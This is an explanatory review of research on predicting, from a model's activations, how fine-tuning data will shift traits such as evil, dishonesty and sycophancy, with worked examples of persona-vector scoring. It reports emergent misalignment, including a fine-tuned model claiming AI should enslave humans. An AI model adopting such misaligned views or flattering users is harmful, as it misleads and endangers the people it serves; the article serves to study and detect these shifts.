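# How accurately a model's activations predict trait changes from fine-tuning data

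## What a forecast from fine-tuning data has to predict

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For instance, a company might fine-tune a general-purpose model on its own support conversations so that the model answers in the company's style. This training can also change traits that nobody meant to change. The model may become more inclined to flatter users (sycophancy), make up facts (hallucination) or recommend harm, even on subjects the dataset doesn't cover.

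Developers would rather know how a dataset will change a trait before training than after. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, proposed a way to forecast this. As later papers roughly describe the method, a developer runs the candidate dataset through the model before fine-tuning, records the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each response, and measures how far those numbers lie along a direction that represents the trait. The result is used as the forecast.

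### What fine-tuning changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. Fine-tuning changes these weights. The training program gives the model a prompt, compares its predictions with the response in the dataset, and adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. Many experiments use LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones.

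A model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to its input, producing a running total called the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. It is a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in the 48-layer model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Activations are attractive for forecasting because anyone with access to the model's weights can read them by running text through the model, without any training.

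Wrong answers to mathematics problems make a good running example because they look harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) built datasets of increasingly wrong solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. One problem asks for 90% of a maximum reward that is half of 240, so the correct answer is 108. A mildly wrong solution is correct until the last multiplication, where it gives 110. A worse one changes "half" to "three times" and gets 324, and one from the worst group misstates both quantities and gets 240. All the solutions are fluent and confidently worded, and none contains anything harmful. Even so, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst.

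Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on data from one narrow domain. In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned responses 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. These responses included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

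*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, under which both the question and the harmful content of the answer must fall outside the training domain, and the change must not be just a loss of ability. After training on wrong sums, another wrong sum would not count, but advice to poison a colleague would.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two kinds of explanation for why training on wrong sums affects anything other than sums. On the inference account, the data is evidence about the kind of author who would write it. Training revises a general representation of that author, which feeds into every answer, so every answer shifts. On the accumulation account, the broad shift is a by-product, because the weight changes that reduce error on the narrow task also happen to control unrelated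 behaviour.

One control from Betley and colleagues supports the inference account. They trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching, and similar misalignment did not appear. Nadaf took a few directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning, and removed them from the activations throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, this is only one model, and the intervention also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to produce, which makes the result harder to interpret. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open because each explanation rests on its own mix of data, models and training setups.

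If fine-tuning mostly works along structure the model already contains, the model's activations on the data before training have a fair chance of showing how its traits will change. If the broad changes are instead a by-product of the optimisation, those activations may reveal little about them.

### How to make a trait direction

A trait direction, or persona vector, is a direction in activation space that separates responses showing a trait from responses that do not. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, lay out the recipe. For the trait "evil" it goes like this:

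1. Write two opposed instructions for the model, one that elicits evil behaviour and one that suppresses it.
2. Put a set of questions to the model under each instruction and sample its responses. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash; an evil response is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues crossed 20 such prompts with five phrasings of the instruction.
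3. Have a second language model, the judge, rate every response from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard those that fall short on either.
4. For each remaining response, take the activations at one chosen layer and average them over the tokens of the response. Then average over all the evil responses, and separately over all the harmless ones.
5. Subtract the harmless average from the evil one.

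Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use the same difference of averages. In symbols, for layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{+} - \bar h_\ell^{-}$$

Here $\bar h_\ell^{+}$ is the average activation over responses that show the trait, and $\bar h_\ell^{-}$ is the average over those that do not. For example, if activations had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for evil responses and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction would be (2, 0). The second number is zero because it is the same in both averages.

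However, the vector includes every systematic difference between the responses. If evil responses also tend to be shorter or blunter, that goes into the vector too. The standard recipe doesn't guard against this. Nadaf does, by having the model read the same response twice, once after an instruction that presents the speaker as reckless and once after one that presents the speaker as careful. The words of the response are identical, so they cannot account for the difference.

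Extracting a direction for a trait also depends on the model producing that trait on request. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an evil direction from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in the usual way, because it refused whenever the instruction contained the word "evil" and so gave them no evil responses to average. They had to use a vector from a fine-tuned variant instead. Someone also has to choose which traits to test. A dataset of wrong arithmetic answers gives no reason to test for evil rather than dishonesty or overconfidence, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that this kind of detector covers only the traits on its list.

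### Trait score and trait shift

The outcome needs a number as well. A trait score is a rating, usually from 0 to 100, of how strongly a model's answers show a trait. The evaluator puts a fixed set of questions to the model, a judge rates the answers, and the score is the average. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a judge whose possible ratings count in proportion to the probability that the judge assigns to each, which gives a finer reading than a single sampled number. The trait shift is then

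$$\text{trait shift} = S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}$$

where $S$ is the trait score after and before fine-tuning. A model whose evil score goes from 1 to 25 has a shift of 24.

The subtraction removes behavior the model already showed, but not the general effects of fine-tuning. Removing those requires a matched control, a dataset built the same way except for the one feature being tested. In the running example, the control contains the same problems with correct solutions. Domingues and colleagues had controls with identical prompts for twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, and found almost no misalignment after training on the controls.

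The measured shift depends on which questions the model is asked, so a forecast of no change can be right on one set of questions and wrong on another. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models fine-tuned on a dataset of wrong mathematics. On the eight questions that most studies have used since the first work on emergent misalignment, the average score was 0.00. On questions written to probe deception, the same fine-tuned models had shifted by 0.31.

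The 0.31 needs some care too. Domingues and colleagues count the share of answers that show a behaviour, and express the change as a fraction of the room left for it to grow:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A rate that rises from 0.50 to 0.65 therefore gives 0.30. Deception started high in their models, between 0.46 and 0.70, so modest changes produce large numbers. An average also hides differences between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven from one question to the next.

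### Steering, drift and prediction

Papers on trait directions make three separate claims about them, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

One claim is that a direction can steer a model, meaning that adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues raised evil ratings this way by 12.8 points on average, from a baseline of 1.6. The earliest vectors they could extract, when the model had been trained on well under 1% of its text, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final direction (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular). Early vectors like these still steered the finished model. So the evidence for steering is good, but a vector that steers well is not necessarily the right one for measuring data.

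Another claim is that activations drift along the direction during fine-tuning as the trait shifts. Chen and colleagues reported a strong correlation between the drift and the change in the trait, according to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, who saw similar drift in their own models after training them on wrong answers. The drift is useful for monitoring, but measuring it requires the fine-tuned model, and anyone who has that model can also test for the trait by asking it questions.

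The claim is that the dataset's projection, computed *before* training, predicts the trait shift. Neither steering nor drift implies this. Steering adds a displacement of a chosen size, while fine-tuning changes the weights by however much it takes to fit the responses. A response can lie far along the evil direction and have almost no effect because the model would have written much the same thing anyway. Kowal and colleagues raise this concern about the simplest version of the score. Conversely, a page of wrong sums might have a small projection onto the direction and still shift the trait a lot once the model trains on it.

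### What would make a forecast useful

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the task formally in *From Data to Behavior*. An estimator $\Psi$ takes a training set $D$ and the model before training, $M_{\theta_0}$, and predicts the rate of unwanted behaviour after training, $P = \Psi(D, M_{\theta_0})$. They treat prediction for a single example, $\Psi(x_i, M_{\theta_0})$, as a separate task and leave it for later work.

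A forecast should at least rank datasets correctly by how much they shift the trait, for example when comparing several sets of wrong solutions. Real choices are usually harder because a developer may be comparing mathematics with recipes or customer emails, and a score that ranks datasets correctly within one subject may not do so across subjects.

Estimating the size of the change is harder. Wang and colleagues average the activations of a dataset, inject that average into the model while it answers test questions, and use the altered answers as the forecast. Training on one of their datasets increased the model's preference for Ronald Reagan, though the text had no visible link to him. Qwen3-14B named him as its favourite leader 9.4% of the time before training and 98.4% after. The forecast was 22.0%, and that was the best result over a range of injection strengths. It had the right direction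 but would have badly misled a developer who had decided that 22% was tolerable.

The size of the shift also depends on the model. Over the same thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues measured an average shift of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. They suspect that Qwen's small shift is related to its unusual architecture, in which LoRA modifies the attention components of only 16 of the 64 layers. If so, inspecting the data would not reveal the cause, which is how the training method interacts with the model.

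A forecast also has to identify which examples are responsible for a trait change. In practice, datasets mix good and bad examples, and it is wasteful to discard a whole dataset because a tenth of it is bad. Kowal and colleagues test this by mixing good and bad examples half and half, with mathematical errors as one of the bad kinds, then removing the examples with the highest scores and training again. Retraining is necessary because some bad examples raise the trait score more than others, which labels alone don't show.

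Finally, a forecast should not flag harmless data. The insecure code that users requested for teaching is a hard case, because the code is the same as in the harmful dataset and only the request differs. A score that responds only to the insecure code would flag both. When harmful datasets are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct flags. If 5 in 100 candidate datasets would shift a trait, and a forecast catches all 5 but also flags a tenth of the rest, about two in three flags are wrong.

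A forecast has to improve on fine-tuning the model and measuring its traits directly. On a single graphics processor, Wang and colleagues needed 2,519 seconds to fine-tune Qwen3-14B on one of their datasets and 449 seconds to produce the forecast. The forecast saved about 35 minutes, which is hardly enough to justify a wrong answer. Forecasting is more useful when training runs are long, when there are many candidate datasets, or when the score can identify examples worth removing.

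## How a dataset is scored along a trait direction

To score a candidate dataset, a developer runs each prompt $x$ and its response $y$ through the original model and averages the activations over the response, as when extracting the trait direction $v$. This gives one list of numbers, $a(x,y)$, for each example.

### Raw projection and projection difference

The simplest score is the raw projection, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter:

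$$s_{\text{raw}}(x,y) = \hat v^\top a(x,y), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Each example's score is the dot product of its activation and $\hat v$, the trait direction rescaled to length 1. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which measures how far the activation extends along the trait direction. The dataset's score is the average of its examples' scores. Averaging the activations first and then taking one dot product gives the same number.

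A raw projection has no meaningful zero, because texts on different subjects have different positions along the direction even without the trait. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports onto a dishonesty direction, and the four subjects had different baselines. On a scale standardised across all datasets, the sports answers stayed below zero even when they were extremely wrong.

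The projection difference deals with this by subtracting the model's own answer to the same prompt:

$$s_{\text{diff}}(x,y) = \hat v^\top \left[ a(x,y) - a(x,y') \right]$$

The response $y'$ is what the model writes for prompt $x$ before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues attribute this formula to *Persona Vectors*, by Chen and colleagues. The subtraction removes whatever the two responses share, such as the subject of the prompt and the amount of the trait that the model already shows on that prompt.

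The two scores can disagree. Take activations with only two numbers and a trait direction of (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1.

| | Mean activation, dataset | Raw projection | Mean activation, model's own answers | Projection of own answers | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (2, 3) | 3.6 | (1.5, 1) | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Dataset B | (4, 2) | 4.0 | (2.5, 3) | 3.9 | 0.1 |

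For dataset A, the raw projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Dataset B has a higher raw projection, but A has a much higher projection difference, so the two scores rank the datasets in opposite orders. Suppose the trait is evil and B consists of dialogue for villains in crime novels. The model already writes villains' dialogue this way, so training on B would teach it little. A might consist of everyday questions with nasty answers, whereas the model's own answers are friendly. If fine-tuning moves a model from its own answers towards those in the dataset, training on A is more likely to increase the trait.

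### Subtracting a control or an average

The projection difference still contains every other difference between the dataset's responses and the model's own, such as the headings and bullet points that many models tend to use. Any of these that lies partly along the trait direction adds to the score.

A matched control removes it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used this variant for datasets that each teach one false fact, for example that Britain voted to stay in the European Union. The control answers the same questions with the true fact. The instructions on length and style came from the same pool for both, so answer length could not differ by design. For a dataset $D$ with control $C$, and bars for averages over a dataset, the score is

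$$s_{\text{control}}(D) = \hat v^\top \left[ \bar a(D) - \bar a(C) \right]$$

They also standardised each trait's scores by dividing them by their spread, so that traits whose scores naturally vary more don't look more important.

A control can change the score substantially. Suppose dataset A holds wrong solutions to mathematics problems in a terse style, and the control holds correct solutions in the same style. The control's mean activation is (2, 2.75), which projects to 3.4, so the score against the control is 3.6 − 3.4 = 0.2. Of the projection difference of 1.9, the terse style therefore contributed 1.7 and the errors only 0.2.

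The 0.2 figure is not always the better forecast, because training on A would teach the model the terse style along with the errors. If that style made answers look more callous to a judge, the trait score would rise for that reason too. The projection difference corresponds to the trait shift, while the score against a control corresponds to the gap between two fine-tuned models, one trained on the dataset and one on its control. The score against a control is the right one for studying the effect of errors, but it is rarely available for real data, because no company has a second copy of its support conversations that differs in only one feature.

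Another option is to subtract the average of all the training data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used it to look for the origin of sycophancy in the training data of three open models:

$$s_{\text{centred}}(x,y) = \hat v^\top \left[ a(x,y) - \mu \right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation over a pooled sample from every training stage. A score of zero means "like the average training example", which makes single scores easier to interpret. Subtracting $\mu$ doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts every score by the same amount. If the pool were half A and half B, $\mu$ would be (3, 2.5), which projects to 3.8. A would then score −0.2 and B 0.2, still 0.4 apart.

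Subtracting a single average doesn't remove the constant offset between chat-formatted text and plain text, although Yang and colleagues give this as a reason for centring. The same amount is subtracted from both formats, so the gap between them stays the same. Removing it requires a separate reference for each format. Yang and colleagues also computed a variant that used 1,200 web documents and 1,200 everyday chats as neutral references, and it shifted each dataset by an amount that depended on its format.

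They also decided against cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the activation's length and so depends only on the angle. They thought it would favour short, low-norm examples regardless of content. In the worked example, A's activation has length 3.61 and B's has length 4.47, so their cosines are about 1.00 and 0.89. A now scores higher than B, although their projections haven't changed.

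The typical size of activations differs between models and between layers, so a value of 1.9 on any of these scores need not mean the same thing in two different models.

### From influence functions to projection difference

Kowal and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference between activations to predict the effect of training. They derive the projection difference from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more.

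The derivation needs a loss $L(z,\theta)$, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives a low probability to the response in example $z$. It also needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss. At that point the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Now give one example a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the device that *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) uses to define influence. The balance breaks, and the weights must move until the gradients cancel again:

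$$\left.\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, a small move restores the balance. Where it is nearly flat, the weights have to travel further. For any measure of behaviour $\phi$, the influence of the example is then

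$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

and a positive value means that extra weight on the example raises $\phi$.

In the usual version, $\phi$ is the loss on a test answer. Kowal and colleagues instead use the projection of the layer $\ell$ activations onto a trait direction while the model processes a test question and answer, $\phi = v^\top a_\ell(x_{\text{test}})$, and call the result Concept Influence. Weights above layer $\ell$ cannot affect activations at layer $\ell$, so the formula omits any changes training makes to those weights, though these changes may determine whether the trait appears in the written answer.

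The starting formula is an idealisation. It requires a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that a neural network may not have finished converging when someone applies the formula. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), the Hessians of deep networks are not invertible, so $H^{-1}$ does not strictly exist. Kowal and colleagues use an approximate Hessian and add a small constant to it. The formula also describes a tiny change at the end of training, while a developer making a forecast wants to know about a whole training run that hasn't started.

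The derivation then replaces the Hessian $H$ with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the gradients of the trait and of the loss multiply to 1 for each. Using the true Hessian means dividing each product by the weight's curvature, so the weights contribute 0.1 and 10. With the identity, both contribute 1, and the hundredfold difference between them is lost.

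Gradient descent justifies this step better than calling it an approximation to the Hessian does. One small step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and so changes the trait projection by about $-\eta\, \nabla_\theta\phi^\top \nabla_\theta L(z)$. Apart from $\eta$, this is the same expression, and it needs neither a convex loss nor a finished training run. It can be computed at the weights the model has before fine-tuning, when the forecast is made. However, it covers only a single step. TracIn follows gradients throughout training, but *Integrated Influence* (2025) cautions that even then, similar gradients may not be a good proxy for influence. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas many training runs use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight. *On Representational and Functional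 Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) accordingly treats raw and Adam-adjusted gradients as different representations of an example.

**Replacing the Jacobian product.** A Jacobian $J$ records how each weight affects each number in the activation. With it, Kowal and colleagues rewrite the product of the two gradients in terms of activations:

$$\nabla_\theta\phi^\top \nabla_\theta L(z) = v^\top M\, \nabla_a L(z), \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\, J_{\text{train}}^\top$$

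The matrix $M$ describes how a push on the activations for the training example carries over to the activations for the test question. $M$ is also set to the identity, which amounts to assuming that every push carries over in full and in the same direction, from any training example to any question.

I think of no harsher simplification in the chain, because $M$ is where generalisation happens.

Whether training on wrong sums changes the answer to a question about a lost wallet depends on $M$. In the worked example, the push from the model's own answers to the dataset is (0.5, 2) for A and (1.5, −1) for B. With $M$ as the identity, the scores are 1.9 and 0.1, as before. If the second number carried over at a tenth of its strength, A would score 0.46 and B 0.82, reversing the ranking. The formula at this point also no longer includes the test question, so the score is the same whichever questions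 the evaluator asks later.

**Replacing the loss gradient.** The remaining term, $\nabla_a L$, describes how the loss on the training response changes as the activations change. Kowal and colleagues replace it with the difference between the activations for the training response and for the model's own response, which they treat as approximately proportional to it. The proportionality would be exact if the loss were half the squared distance between the two activations. The actual loss is computed from next-token probabilities and can differ widely from that distance. For example, if a solution is correct until it ends in 110 instead of 108, the one wrong token barely changes the average activation over the whole response, but the loss on that token can be large if the model gives 108 a high probability. The activation difference discards how improbable the response is under the model. Because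 the factor of proportionality is unknown, the derivation can at best support a ranking of datasets, not an estimate of the size of the shift.

**The signs.** Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in the general influence formula but omit it from Concept Influence onwards. They then equate the loss gradient with the training activation minus the model's own. The gradient points the other way, since moving towards the training response should lower the loss. With both signs restored,

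$$-v^\top \nabla_a L(z) \;\propto\; v^\top\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

which is the projection difference. The two omissions cancel and the final formula has the correct sign, but anyone who ranked examples by the intermediate expression $v^\top \nabla_a L$ would get the order backwards.

Dropping the model's own response then gives the raw projection, which discards the point from which training starts.

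Kowal and colleagues also compared the scores that the methods gave to the same examples. Raw projection, projection difference and Concept Influence nearly always correlated more strongly with one another than the two projections did with ordinary influence functions. Outside the medical dataset, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, so using a trait direction as the target changes the ranking considerably. Kowal and colleagues conclude that projections and Hessian-based methods measure different notions of influence, which is in tension with describing one as an approximation of the other. The derivation is a reason to try the projection difference, but experiments are needed to establish its accuracy.

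### What the scores cost

Kowal and colleagues timed the four methods on 1,000 examples from a dataset of extreme political opinions.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 57 seconds | 20.4 times as fast |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times as fast |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | about the same |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 1 |

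The projection difference takes 85 seconds longer than the raw projection, mainly because the model has to generate its own responses. If the times grow in proportion to the number of examples, 100,000 examples would take about an hour and a half with raw projection, four hours with projection difference and 32 hours with influence functions.

The gap is wider in practice because the times for the two gradient methods exclude approximating the inverse Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that doing this well for a single test query may take thousands of iterations. Gradients are also much larger than activations, which are a few thousand numbers each. *LoRIF* (2026) describes storing or recomputing a gradient for every training example as a separate bottleneck. A developer who keeps the activations can score the same data for another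 trait with almost no extra computation.

Kowal and colleagues also took the test answers for both gradient methods from the fine-tuned model, so their procedure can't predict trait changes before fine-tuning. Those methods suit a developer who already has a misbehaving model and wants to find the training examples responsible. The projections need only the original model, and in the filtering experiments they often did about as well as influence functions.

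### Layer, tokens and sample size

The direction and the activations must come from the same layer, and researchers choose that layer in different ways. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in short-answer writing and grading, uses one layer about halfway up each model, because earlier work found middle layers the most effective for steering. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, where steering had stable and interpretable effects. Kowal and colleagues also use layer 20 for that model, and layer 16 for Llama-3.1-8B.

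Yang and colleagues tested each layer by adding the sycophancy direction at several strengths while the model answered 300 two-option questions. They chose the layer where steering moved the probability of the sycophantic option over the widest range, which was layer 15, 13 and 12 for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 respectively. A rule that also required steering to work well in both directions gave layers 16, 26 and 28. When they judged free-form answers instead, steering at layer 15 had the largest effect in all three models. The results differed partly because most of the two-option questions offered "Agree" and "Disagree", and strong steering pushed the models towards "Agree" even where disagreeing was the sycophantic answer.

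All these tests select a layer for steering rather than for forecasting. A more direct approach would be to fine-tune on a few datasets, find the layer whose scores best match the measured trait shifts, and then test that layer on other datasets.

The score also depends on which tokens the activations come from. *Persona Matters* lists three options: the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last token of the prompt. Only the response average works for the projection difference. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same whichever response follows, and both prompt-based options give a difference of zero.

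*EPSVec* (2026), which uses activation vectors to generate synthetic data, provides some indirect support for averaging. On film reviews, averaging over all tokens instead of taking the last one raised MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text, from 66.5 to 72.3 at one privacy setting. However, the last token did slightly better on a classification test. Generating data is a different task from forecasting trait changes, so these results only show that averaging is a reasonable default.

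Averages are unreliable for very short and very long responses. Yang and colleagues found that answers of one or two tokens received extreme scores, because there is little to average over. In a long response, a few high projections are diluted by the other tokens. If 10 tokens out of 200 project at 5 and the rest at 0, the response scores 0.25. Yang and colleagues also cut off each text after 1,024 tokens, so anything later had no effect on the score.

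A sample of examples is enough to estimate a dataset's average score. Yang and colleagues scored up to 400 examples from each chat dataset, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used 70 question-and-answer templates per false fact. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the sample size. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin is about ±0.10 with 400 examples and ±0.23 with 70. Dataset A's projection difference of 1.9 would be clearly above zero with either sample size, while B's 0.1 would be hard to tell from zero even with 400 examples. These margins cover only sampling error, not how well the score predicts the trait change.

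Small samples often miss rare harmful examples. If 1 in 1,000 examples is harmful, a random sample of 400 contains none of them about two times in three. Yang and colleagues report the share of examples with extreme scores alongside the mean, which helps when harmful examples are common enough to appear in the sample. A developer who wants to remove individual examples has to score the whole dataset.

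## How closely dataset scores track later trait shifts

Papers since *Persona Vectors* (July 2025) restate its claim about dataset scores with varying strength. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) write in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* that the original work used persona vectors to monitor, predict and mitigate the changes that fine-tuning causes. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) likewise describes the vectors as predicting and controlling those changes. Kowal and colleagues more specifically credit the original work with showing that the vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will cause a trait. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are more cautious. They mention a strong correlation only for the drift after training, and they describe projecting training data as a proposal for flagging suspicious datasets.

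These summaries restate the result without adding evidence, and none gives a correlation coefficient for the dataset scores. A direct replication would use one model to score a range of datasets for a trait, fine-tune that model separately on each dataset, and compare the scores with the resulting shifts in the trait. The two closest independent studies, one on wrong answers and one on sycophancy, each omit part of this procedure.

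Even the drift measured after training does not fully predict behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues tracked how far four models moved along a weighted combination of seven trait directions. Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B moved by about the same amount, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. The two runs did differ in their full profiles over the seven traits. A dataset score could therefore predict the drift along one direction perfectly and still fail to predict the change in behaviour.

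### Wrong answers in five grades

To build their sets of increasingly wrong answers, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had a model answer each question wrongly and then rewrite its answer three times, each time making it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the ratings determined which of five datasets it went into. They did this for mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, which gave twenty datasets. The grading itself seems solid. On 350 mathematics answers, the larger GPT-4.1 agreed with the ratings at a Spearman correlation of 0.90. (Spearman compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.)

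Before any fine-tuning, each dataset's projections onto eight trait directions were averaged. The averages for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a calculating willingness to manipulate others) rose with wrongness in all four subjects, and overconfidence rose at every step. For dishonesty, the Spearman correlation between projection and grade ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across the subjects, with a median of 0.80. Misalignment also rose with wrongness, reaching over 60% in mathematics. The same three traits drifted furthest when the fine-tuned models answered 50 neutral questions, so the projections gave a fair indication of which traits would shift.

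With only five grades, a high rank correlation can easily occur by chance. Of the 120 ways to order five datasets, 14 (about 12%) give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.70 with the true order. The chance of this happening in four subjects is about 1 in 5,000 if the subjects are independent. The upward trend is therefore very likely real, but its strength within any one subject is uncertain.

These correlations are between the projection and wrongness. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also compared the projections of all twenty datasets with measured misalignment, and found correlations of 0.05 for dishonesty, 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. The correlation for dishonesty fell almost to zero because the subjects had different baselines.

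An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose five mathematics datasets have projections of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and cause misalignment of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, while five cooking datasets have projections of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and cause misalignment of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The correlation is perfect within each subject but zero across all ten datasets. Suppose also that correct answers project to 0 in mathematics and to 4 in cooking. Subtracting these control values from the projections puts both subjects on a scale from 1 to 5, and the pooled correlation rises to 0.82.

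Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used raw projections for the pooled comparison, so the 0.05 is evidence against using them as a common scale across subjects, but it doesn't show how well the projection difference would have done. They had correct answers for every subject, and it would have been interesting to see the twenty scores with the projections of those answers subtracted.

The experiment differs from a direct test in other ways too. The scores came from Qwen2.5-7B, while the headline misalignment figures came from Qwen3.6-27B. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model, but they don't say which model's misalignment they used in the pooled comparison. The outcome was general misalignment, not a shift in dishonesty or machiavellianism, so a low correlation for dishonesty might mean only that dishonest models aren't always the most misaligned. The three traits stand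 out partly because they drifted most after training, so a developer choosing beforehand would have had no obvious reason to trust machiavellianism, with a correlation of 0.78, over dishonesty, with 0.05.

The paper also reports higher correlations between misalignment and the original model's belief in the training answers. Belief here is the probability that the model gives to an answer of that wrongness when the alternative is the correct answer. The less the model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became. For each subject, the correlation was stronger than 0.8 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and stronger than 0.7 on another set. Measuring belief requires no fine-tuning, so it could also serve as a forecast, but it involves no trait direction, and these correlations are therefore not evidence for projections.

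A correlation of 0.96 in the same paper is even further from a test of dataset scores, because it relates misalignment to how strongly a model still represents a true fact after training on the false version. It also leaves out one fact, about Pluto, that did not fit. In those experiments, the projections did not distinguish two framings of the same false facts that misaligned the model to different degrees.

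### Sycophancy in three open training pipelines

Yang and colleagues applied a projection score to ordinary training data with no planted errors. They chose SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 because the developers released the training data and saved copies of the models from each stage. The pre-training text behind Tülu 3 was an exception, so Yang's team used a proxy for it. The first stage is pre-training on general text, sometimes followed by mid-training on a smaller and better selection. The next is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the kind of fine-tuning discussed so far. Preference training then shows the model a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

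Sycophancy seems to arise mostly before preference training, although many researchers blame that stage because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage with three benchmarks, which test whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back (SycEval), sides with the user's stated opinions (Perez), and flatters users who ask for personal advice (ELEPHANT). After SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

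They computed the sycophancy direction from 450 two-option questions in which the user first states an opinion. For each question, they took the activations for the letter of the answer that matches the user's opinion and subtracted those for the letter of the other answer. They then scored samples of each stage's data with the centred projection, where zero is the average for that model's whole pipeline. Pre-training text scored lowest in all three models. SFT data scored higher than preference data for Tülu 3, lower for OLMo 3, and the same for SmolLM3 (0.025 each).

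The table lists these scores next to the change in each benchmark over the stage, in percentage points. It omits SFT for SmolLM3 because the change from the base model also includes a separate mid-training stage. Projections are comparable only within a model.

| Model and stage | Mean projection | Opinions (Perez) | Personal advice (ELEPHANT) | Pushback (SycEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, SFT | +0.052 | +8.0 | +31.0 | −17.9 |
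| OLMo 3, preference | +0.066 | +2.2 | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | +0.014 | +12.7 | +27.0 | −8.1 |
| Tülu 3, preference | +0.001 | +7.2 | −0.8 | −5.8 |
| SmolLM3, preference | +0.025 | 0.0 | −2.4 | −5.4 |

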